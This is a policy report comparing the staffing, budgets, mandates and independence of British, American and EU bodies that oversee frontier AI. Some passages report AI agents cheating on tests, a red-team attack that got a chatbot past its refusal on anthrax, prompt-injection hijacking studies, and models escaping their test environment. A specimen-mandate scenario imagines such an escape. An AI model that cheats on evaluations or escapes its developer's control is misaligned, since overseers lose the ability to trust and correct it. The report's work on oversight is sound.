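# Staffing and Mandates of Government Bodies Overseeing Advanced AI

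## The government bodies that oversee advanced AI today

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer a chemistry question and book a flight, whereas earlier systems did one job each. In 2026 the frontier included Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and cheaper models will probably soon be able to do what only those models could. Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A government that studies frontier models therefore also gets a few months' warning about open-weight models with similar abilities, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

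An oversight body is a government organisation that tests, advises on or regulates frontier models. The term includes bodies with no power to compel anyone, such as the British and American ones.

Much of the work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing. Evaluators can test capability by having a model try to break into a practice network. Tendencies are harder to test. NIST (2026), an update on the American standards agency's AI work, describes research on AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that try to cheat on standardised tests to score higher. In a test of safeguards, evaluators try to get past a model's protections. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express in May 2026, opens with four AISI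 experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. It refuses. They then run an algorithm that sends it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and eventually it gives a detailed answer.

Officials who only read developers' reports see the results of tests that someone else chose, ran and wrote up. A developer that stopped testing at the first refusal could truthfully report that its model refuses. Officials can check whether the report is internally consistent, but not whether a harder attack would have worked. To find that out, they need the model, computing power and people who know how to attack it. According to NIST, security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model holds up against an attacker who adapts.

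A test can miss a serious mistake even when the developer isn't hiding anything. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, gives an example in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will pass an agent that made a huge mistake in the process, and a reader who sees only the final score can't tell.

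The company that writes the report also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to sell the model. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The best evidence that outside testing adds something comes from the companies' own documents. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the papers OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and its sister model Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found. But these companies let AISI test their models, so their papers are little guide to what a less willing developer would leave out of its report.

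### Britain, the United States and the European Union

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had operated since April 2023, according to OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The government set up the institute in November 2023, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and it has had its present name since February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff attack models, tell the developer what they found, and test again once the developer has tried to fix it. One team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips. The institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). It also maintains Inspect, a free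 software framework for running evaluations, and briefs ministers. In November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. It sits within NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. NIST's official CAISSI page describes it as industry's main federal contact for testing. CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. Its other jobs look more like trade policy: assessing foreign models, tracking the competition with other countries, and guarding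 American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

The centre's day-to-day work includes automated tests of programming, reasoning and mathematics, and quick assessments of new Chinese models. Its staff have built an imitation office suite with thousands of machine-written files to study hijacking, in which text planted by an attacker takes control of an AI agent. They also chair a taskforce that brings in specialists from the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce gives the centre somewhat wider reach than its size suggests, at least for testing.

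In Brussels, the AI Office oversees advanced AI. It is part of the European Commission, which set it up to carry out the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024. The office is broader than the other two bodies. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, with responsibilities that include robotics, health and the promotion of innovation. One of them, AI Safety, handles the most capable models. It spent its first two years largely on preparation, including a code of practice to help developers meet their obligations. Its staff check how companies assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, which include help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. Since 2 August 2026 they have been able to demand information and access to models, and companies that don't comply can be fined.

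### Headcounts and budgets

Published figures for all three bodies conflict, and some of the conflicts disappear once one looks at what each figure counts.

DSIT has allocated AISI £240m from its research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60m a year. A September 2026 column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, dates the £240m to 2025, when the government made the settlement, and puts the annual budget at about £66m. The £66m is not a grant on top of the £240m. Uneven spending across the four years or money from outside the research budget could explain the difference between the annual figures, but the £60m average is better supported because it is based on a government document.

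In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI £120m on top of the existing £240m, and the Budget later that month confirmed it, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The Treasury did not say over what period the money would be spent. If it covers the same four years, the average rises to £90m a year; if ministers want it spent sooner, the early years will get much more than that. In May, five months before the Treasury's announcement, the Indian Express had put AISI's total backing at £360m. That matches the sum of £240m and £120m only by coincidence, and presumably includes money from the institute's first years.

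CAISI received $10m in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press gave the same annual figure in November. The $55m sometimes cited instead probably covers AI work across NIST and should not count as the centre's own budget without better evidence. A House bill would provide $20m a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100m, but it has neither amount.

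The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report, $10m is roughly £7.5m, so the ratio matches a British budget of £60m a year, without the October addition. In July, Transformer put AISI's funding at "almost six times" CAISSI's, which matches neither British figure and may be based on an earlier year.

Headcounts are less certain. DSIT and the AI Security Institute (AISI) both say that AISI has more than 100 technical staff, meaning people who build, test or analyse AI systems or their hazards. The New York Times reported a total of "roughly 100 employees", but that figure is either slightly out of date or limited to technical staff. The true total also includes any policy and administrative staff.

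The best evidence of CAISSI's size is indirect. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISSI. If AISI had 100 to 120 people at the time, CAISSI had fewer than about 40. Staff have since left CAISSI, and as of November it had no permanent director, so even that estimate may be too high.

The AI Office has grown steadily. Its page listed more than 125 staff in May 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, put the total above 140, with over 40 in the safety unit, in a parliamentary reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. In August, a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to Dagens PS's Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

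Press counts of the safety unit are lower than the commissioner's. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people; tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian account that draws on Politico, reports 37; and a researcher in the Swedish report estimates 35. The commissioner may have counted support staff or people about to start. The commissioner's count comes from a formal reply to Parliament and deserves more weight than a newspaper's tally, but all four counts fall between 35 and the low forties, so they roughly agree on the unit's size.

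Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was expanding by "an additional 38 people". If taken literally, that would bring the total to about 180, but an official gave a figure of 145 days later. Because 38 is close to the size of the existing safety unit, it seems more likely that AP described that unit as new, or that the 38 had not yet arrived.

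| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no statute giving it powers (November 2026) | Part of NIST; a bill to write it into law was before Congress (July 2026) | Part of the Commission, with powers from the EU AI Act (August 2026) |
| Total staff | More than 100; exact total unclear (November 2026) | Probably fewer than 40, inferred from Transformer (July 2026) | About 145, of whom roughly 40 work on safety (August 2026) |
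| Technical staff | More than 100 (November 2026) | No reliable figure | Most of the safety unit (mid-2026) |
| Annual budget | £60m on average (July 2026), plus £120m over an unstated period (October 2026) | $10m (November 2026) | No separate figure |
| Power to compel | None (November 2026) | None (July 2026) | Can demand information and model access, impose fines and restrict sales (August 2026) |

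The staff rows may not be directly comparable. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit have "technical backgrounds", particularly in cybersecurity, which could include officials with engineering degrees who now draft guidelines. DSIT's "technical staff" seems closer to people whose job is testing models. On either reading, technical expertise and legal power are concentrated in different bodies. AISI has the largest known technical team of the three but cannot compel companies to answer its questions. The AI Office has perhaps 40 people to assess whether it should use its power to keep a model off the European market.

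The British gap is partly the government's choice. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, announced no such plan and replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By December 2026, the government's tone had changed more than the law. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister warned of a "dangerous tipping point" and asked the companies to work with the institute, but did not say he would require them to.

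### Smaller bodies

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have set up organisations like AISI, often with British help. The OECD names Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore among those that modelled theirs on the British institute, and the New York Times adds India. Several national institutes already use Inspect, so they can run each other's tests without rebuilding them. Britain has a formal agreement with Singapore's institute and coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to a March 2026 answer by the same minister, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December the prime minister offered AISI's expertise to other governments. Working with Britain may be sensible for small countries, since few can hire 100 specialists,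 but it makes them dependent on access that Britain itself has only through the goodwill of American companies.

Good staff and broad powers do not guarantee that any of these bodies' findings will be binding on anyone. In 2026, the American centre's staff appear to have tested Mythos days before their parent department, Commerce, blocked it under export controls. According to Transformer, their results had little influence on the decision.

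## Deciding what the body is for

The Commerce Department could block Mythos because it had legal powers over exports, while its testers could only provide results. One of the first things a government has to decide is whether testers should have powers of their own, and the decision is hard to reverse. Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future* that institutions resist change, and that governments facing something unexpected often turn to existing institutions because building new ones takes longer. So a body's first mandate tends to shape what the government can do years later.

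Stix describes four roles for an AI governance institution: coordinator, analyser, developer and investigator. A list of six functions fits the bodies of 2026 better, partly because it includes promoting the industry, which isn't among her four.

### Six functions

A body that measures AI systems needs access to models, people skilled at attacking them, computing power, and the freedom to report embarrassing results. Measuring conflicts with enforcement because evaluators without legal powers depend on developers' goodwill, which enforcement can use up. It also conflicts with promotion because a manager who has to help an industry grow has a reason to dislike bad results.

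Advising ministers requires access to them and staff who can explain a test result in plain English. In a letter of November 2026, for example, AISI warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The same people can measure and advise without much difficulty. But the public could read the letter only because the prime minister asked AISI to publish it, and an institute inside a ministry can't count on such a request. Advisers also have a stake in decisions about whether to give them more power or money.

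Writing standards takes patience and the cooperation of the companies, which know how their systems work and will have to apply the standards. Stix warns that when an institution coordinates many efforts, the participants with the most resources can dominate the shared position. In AI, those would usually be the largest developers. Standards work also conflicts with measuring, though less sharply, because a body that wrote a standard may be slow to admit that its own tests show the standard is useless.

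Licensing and enforcement need a statute, lawyers, an appeals process and thresholds clear enough to defend in court. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has proposed licences for developers whose models exceed certain levels of computing power and general intelligence. A regulator that refuses a licence has to show why, so it needs firmer evidence than a researcher who reports that a model is "probably" dangerous. Licensing conflicts with promotion, and also with investigating incidents, because the regulator may have approved the model that went wrong.

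Investigators need logs, the right to question staff, and witnesses who aren't afraid to talk. Former employees of AI companies told a House of Commons committee about contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can keep staff quiet, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The threat of punishment makes people even less willing to talk, so investigation conflicts with enforcement. In American aviation, a separate board investigates crashes, and since 1975 it has been independent of the department that contains the regulator.

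A body that promotes the industry mostly needs trade officials and good relations with companies. Promotion can help with setting standards, because a common standard makes products easier to sell, but it conflicts with nearly everything else on the list.

### Promotion and safety in one body

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of this conflict. In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission both to encourage them to build reactors and to make sure the reactors were safe. Utilities didn't have to build reactors, and strict safety rules might have discouraged them.

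The commission tried to keep the two jobs apart. In 1961 it moved its licensing staff into a separate branch with its own director, but it left safety research with the division that developed reactors. By the late 1960s the head of that division, Milton Shaw, was giving priority to a new type, the breeder reactor, over safety work on the water-cooled reactors that utilities were ordering. The licensing staff therefore had to judge designs without research they wanted, including research on emergency cooling.

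The commission also withheld its experts' findings on reactor accidents until 1973. In the mid-1960s they had updated a 1957 study of the worst possible accident and estimated greater damage. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the commission's licensing rules did not comply with a new environmental law. By 1974 supporters of nuclear power had joined the critics in wanting to split the commission, because a regulator that few people trusted could not reassure the public that reactors were safe.

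The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and got its own research office, so it no longer had to ask the people promoting nuclear power for evidence. Reactor development went to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. But after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new regulator still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

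Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, thinks one government can pursue both aims. He chairs President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he said on CNBC, adding that the SEC did the same with capital formation and investor protection, Asianet Newsable reported in October 2026.

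The Atomic Energy Commission's failure doesn't prove that every dual mandate fails. The SEC's two aims mostly support each other, because people who expect fraud don't buy shares. Safety also helps promote air travel, because people who expect a crash don't fly. But in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, Congress removed promoting air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties.

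Clayton's argument works best where the customer bears the risk, but much of the risk from frontier models falls on other people. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may never have bought the model, in which case the developer doesn't lose a customer. That makes AI more like nuclear power than like share trading. But the Atomic Energy Commission developed reactors itself, whereas neither CAISSI nor AISI builds frontier models, and that difference favours Clayton's argument.

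### What the renamings changed

The British institute began with "safety" in its name. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its founding paper, discusses AI's benefits for health and growth, then its risks, including misuse. In 2023 the government gave the institute the jobs of evaluating advanced systems, including their effects on society, doing basic research on safety, and sharing information with other governments, companies and researchers. The government also said that the institute was not a regulator.

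When ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

The AI Security Institute has kept its main jobs, and still lists testing, advice to policymakers and research, including more than £15m in grants. Ministers also remained concerned that people might lose control of AI. In an October 2025 answer to the Lords, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd included "risks from autonomous systems" in the institute's list of risks, alongside cyber and chemical-biological risks.

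That same month the institute got an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw this as a step towards defence and "away from safety". But in its letter of November 2026, AISI told the prime minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This is a traditional safety concern, which suggests that the institute had not moved far from safety. The renaming seems to have narrowed its interest in social harms and left its other interests largely unchanged.

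In the United States, the first renaming changed much more. The original institute's 2024 strategy had three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, spread safety practices, and help institutions work together on safety. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which removed the word "safety" from both its name and its purpose. According to NIST (2025), the center's testing and research would be about "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems".

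The centre's duties had changed as well. The staff still had to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but they also had to assess rival countries' systems for back doors and foreign influence, work for American "dominance" of international standards, and resist foreign regulation. Together, the new duties amount to a promotional role. It is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's, because the centre issues no licences and so can't relax them. The danger is that its staff could publish the weaknesses of a Chinese model more readily than those of an American one.

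The second renaming mostly changed the wording. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* repeats the 2025 statement of purpose with "SI" in place of "AI" and lists nearly the same six duties. The staff's work hasn't shifted to superintelligence either. They recently assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that few people would call superintelligent. The loose wording does little harm while every agreement is voluntary. If Congress copied it into a statute, a developer could argue that the law didn't apply because its model wasn't "super intelligence".

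The centre's evaluations are still to focus on "demonstrable risks", and this unchanged phrase may matter more than what changed. It keeps the staff away from speculation, but some of the most useful tests are for dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet. The staff seem to interpret the phrase broadly, since they have also studied models that cheat on tests.

### Tester or regulator

British ministers have defended an arrangement in which AISI tests models before release and other bodies enforce the law afterwards. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, explained it to MPs and peers in February 2026, in evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could stop a system from going into use if someone found a serious risk in it. The clearest example he gave was a set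 of legal conditions on automated decision-making, and he said most other regulators check compliance after release. When she pointed out that medicines need prior approval, he replied that AI is more like the internet.

The best reason to keep AISI away from enforcement is that developers will probably be more candid with people who can't prosecute them. A developer that hands over an unreleased model, explains its safeguards and admits their weak points is giving the government material for a prosecution. In August, according to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it.

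Nobody has measured what companies would withhold from a regulator, so it is hard to say how much candour Britain gets in return for its restraint. Voluntary access has failed before. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cites reporting that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the access it requested to their latest models before release. Computer Weekly reported that a Commons committee was worried about the same problem in 2024. Access had improved by October 2026, but the companies could still withdraw it, and AISI could not stop a release even with full access.

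Part of the British argument comes from confusing a legal basis for AISI with legal power over companies. In January 2025 the government said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, meaning that an act of Parliament would establish it. The aim was to strengthen its *voluntary* work with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). ControlAI cites the promise to support its plan to make AISI a licensing regulator. But a statute can protect a body from abolition without giving it any power over companies, and ministers seem to have intended something closer to that.

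Others have also wanted AISI to take on the larger role. LabourList's opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025) reminded the government of its manifesto promise of binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. It argued for making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and said AISI's expertise made it the natural "regulator of choice". Figueiredo's *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that speakers at an event in Parliament in September 2026 called for licensing and a statutory footing for AISI.

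The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, has argued for combining research and regulation. It proposed a national laboratory to act as the "brain" of an AI regulator, because it sees controlling AI as still a research problem. On this view, a regulator that doesn't do research will write rules for models that are already out of date.

The broadest proposal came on 14 September 2026 from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for a single, independent, statutory AI regulator that would take complaints, set codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. Some high-risk systems would need approval in advance. The committee also wanted to ban certain uses, and Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) lists the development of very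 powerful systems, such as superintelligence, among the candidates for prohibition.

People objected to a single regulator both before and after the report. In the Lords in June, a peer who had served in the previous government preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, and praised AISI as something Britain was doing well (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Britain already has at least 13 regulators with duties that touch on AI (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, 2026). The data protection regulator told the committee that it did not consider the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor add in a law firm's analysis, *AI & Human Rights* (2026), that a central body might not know enough about how hospitals or solicitors use AI.

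These are good objections to one regulator for every use of AI, but they are much weaker against a regulator for a handful of frontier developers, since no existing regulator specialises in deciding whether a model is safe to release. The Commons business committee has proposed a similar body, a new regulator separate from AISI that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, block a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

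This division of labour looks like the best of the British proposals, although developers would be less candid with AISI than the proposal's supporters may hope. Once the regulator has blocked a model because of an AISI finding, developers will all treat AISI's testers as the regulator's informants. The Atomic Energy Commission's history also suggests that the regulator should be able to order tests itself. Otherwise it will depend on another body's research priorities, as the nuclear licensing staff did.

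By the end of 2026 the government had not accepted any of these plans. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A duty to report incidents was under consideration, but Polo noted that it might cover only the victims of an attack and not the AI companies. In late November the prime minister gave AISI another job but no powers to go with it. 10 Downing Street announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

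### A specimen mandate

A mandate for a testing body on the business committee's model could be quite short:

> The institute finds out what frontier models can do, what they tend to do and how well their developers can control them, so that ministers and the regulator can protect the public. It tests frontier models before release and while developers use them internally. It tests a model again after a major change or a serious incident, meaning an event in which a model causes or nearly causes grave harm, or escapes its developer's control. It also investigates serious incidents, advises ministers and publishes its methods. It does not license models, punish companies, promote the industry or certify any model as safe. It tells the minister and the regulator about a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it, and tells Parliament within 30 days what happened and what the institute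 did. It may leave out details that would help an attacker.

Suppose a developer lends the institute a new model. The staff test it for three weeks and find nothing alarming, and the developer plans to release it ten days later. Then, during an internal exercise, several copies of the model break out of their test environment and get into another firm's systems. The developer reports the incident to the institute. A similar incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

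The institute must tell the minister and the regulator within a day. The developer can't claim that its model already passed, because the institute never certified it as safe. The staff ask for the logs and try to reproduce the escape. They may find that they tested one copy at a time, while the company ran hundreds together. Meanwhile, the regulator can delay the release. Britain had no such regulator in late 2026, so the minister there would have to ask the company to wait.

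The case also shows two faults in the mandate. First, the institute is investigating an incident that its own tests failed to predict, so its staff will be tempted to decide that nobody could have foreseen it. Adding a sentence under "Duties" would help: "An outside reviewer examines the institute's tests of any model that later causes a serious incident."

The second fault is harder to fix, because the mandate binds the institute and not the developer. This developer reported the escape and may lose months of sales as a result, which gives the next one a reason to hide an incident. Parliament would have to make reporting compulsory and penalize hiding an incident much more heavily than having one.

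## Placing the body in government and protecting its independence

The specimen mandate sets out the institute's duties but doesn't specify where in government the institute sits or who can dismiss its director. A director who could lose her job over an unwelcome test result may soften the result, whatever the mandate requires.

### Six possible homes

The ratings below are judgements, and a good minister or a bad statute could change most of them.

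| Home | Speed | Access to secrets | Closeness to decisions | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a ministry (AISI) | Fast, since a minister can create it without a statute | Good, if the security agencies cooperate | Close to one minister | High |
| Standards agency (CAISSI, in NIST) | Moderate | Partly borrowed from other departments | Distant | Moderate in theory, high in 2026 |
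| Part of an executive that also makes policy (AI Office) | Slow, because its powers need legislation | Limited, since member states hold most intelligence | Very close | High, and tangled up with trade |
| Intelligence agency | Slow to hire, because of vetting | Best | Close on security, distant on other matters | Moderate, with little public scrutiny |
| Head of government's office | Fastest | Good | Closest | Highest |
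| Independent commission | Slowest | Depends on its statute and clearances | Makes its own decisions | Lowest, where the law protects its members |

The main attraction of placing the body in a ministry is speed. The AI Security Institute describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government", and ministers turned a taskforce into an institute within about seven months in 2023. Ministers can redirect it just as quickly. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its new name and narrower focus at a security conference in Munich in February 2025, without needing a vote in Parliament. In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to help the economy grow.

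The case for putting the body in an intelligence agency is that its staff need secret information. When the UK government founded the institute, it argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because evaluators need very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent is useful, evaluators have to know where people who try to make one usually fail. An intelligence agency can also deal with the public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, regularly publishes advice for companies and households. But publishing bad results about a particular American developer would be more awkward, especially if the agency also wanted to buy that developer's models.

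Staff at a standards agency like NIST specialize in measurement, and companies are used to working with them. But they have little influence over government decisions. The Commerce Department, for example, blocked Mythos without paying much attention to their tests.

The AI Office is close to decisions because it is part of the European Commission, which makes them. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google for abusing its position in online advertising. According to press reports, the fine stalled after the trade commissioner objected, fearing it would endanger a tariff deal with Washington. The Commission imposed the €2.95bn fine a few days later, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation in return. Officials who want to restrict a frontier model should expect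 similar objections from within the Commission. The pressure only delayed Google's fine by a few days, but a delay that short could matter a great deal if a developer were about to release the model.

A unit in the head of government's office can get other departments to respond to its requests. The taskforce that preceded AISI had some of this advantage because its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. But a unit that depends on one leader's enthusiasm may not survive a change of leader, and AISI has worked under three prime ministers in its first three years.

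Regulators are usually set up as independent commissions. A commission normally has several members with fixed terms, so a new government can't replace them all at once. But commissions are slow to set up and can easily be left short of members. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission lacked a quorum for about six months in 2017 and couldn't approve major pipelines during that time. A body that has to decide within days whether a model may go on sale could not work with a gap like that.

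A testing body and a regulator need different places in government. A testing body needs speed and access to secret information more than it needs independence from ministers, provided that ministers can't hide or rewrite its results. A regulator that can keep a product off the market needs independence more, because its decisions will make some companies a lot of money and cost others a lot. The Commons business committee's plan for a regulator separate from AISI is consistent with this.

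### The American centre in 2026

NIST's distance from politics did little to protect CAISSI in 2026. In April the administration hired Collin Burns, an AI researcher, to direct the centre, then removed him within days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. Most people with inside knowledge of frontier models gained it at a frontier developer, and governments usually manage such histories through conflict-of-interest rules. Other researchers at these companies will have noticed that the administration fired Burns instead.

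His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Since then the director of NIST has run the centre as well as the rest of the agency.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began to ask why. By then, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give more money and support to the centre, which tests its systems. A developer might well prefer one familiar federal tester to several unfamiliar state ones.

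According to an October report, three of the centre's officials would move to the White House. On 8 November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

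Critics think the centre is losing its independence and worry that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a wider pattern in which the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for "executive discretion and secrecy". In his view, the administration overlooks consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

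Others think the centre is gaining influence, because a small office inside a standards agency is easy to ignore, while staff who brief the White House may get more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos decision partly supports this view, since distance from the White House didn't make anyone heed the centre's tests.

If the centre were gaining influence, one would expect a bigger budget, a permanent director and at least one decision changed by its tests. In early November its budget hadn't grown and it still had only an acting director. Outsiders wouldn't know if its tests had changed a decision in secret, so the lack of reported cases proves little. The critics' evidence has gaps too. Nobody has produced an example of the White House altering a finding. The centre had also stopped publishing by August, and the informal reporting came to light only in November, so one may not have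 caused the other.

The informality is a problem on either reading. A formal reporting line can specify in writing who receives the results and who may change them. If an official merely asks for a call before a report goes out, Congress has no document to inspect, and the staff have no rule to cite when they want to refuse.

Meanwhile, the president has created a body above the centre, the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October with Jay Clayton in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal government's personnel office. They answer to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and have 120 days to produce a report. The president has asked his council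 of scientific advisers for a separate report on AI's risks.

The force's job is to coordinate federal work on AI so that the United States keeps its lead and Americans benefit. It will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. None of the four named leaders comes from NIST or has a background in testing models. That needn't matter if they ask the centre for evidence and pass it on unaltered. But the force has to coordinate this work and also keep America ahead, the same awkward pair of aims the old Atomic Energy Commission had, and it is much closer to the president than the commission was.

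### The British institute's line to the prime minister

AISI is at least as close to its head of government as CAISSI is, but AISI's connection is mostly public. In August 2025 Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. She reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, and split her time between the institute and Number 10, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

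This gave a technical specialist regular access to the prime minister, which most government scientists lack. It also gave her two jobs that could conflict. As adviser she was supposed to help the country "unlock the benefits" of AI, and when she left the post, the AI minister thanked her for setting up AI Growth Zones as well as for building the institute. There is no sign that the promotional work affected any test, but the combination is odd for a body whose value depends on giving ministers bad news.

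Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The government promised to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". A reporting line that depends on one person can lapse if that person's circumstances change.

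Two months later the institute took a more formal route. On 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. His office published it the next day, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

The letter is mainly about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, it warns that this could substantially speed up progress as early as 2027. The directors drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. At Anthropic, under human supervision, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour workdays' worth of work each day, up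 from about half a workday's worth at the start of the year.

If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking. A mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better one without human involvement. The Straits Times reported that the institute told Burnham this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays an account by Politico, adds that the signs may become available only after the process has begun.

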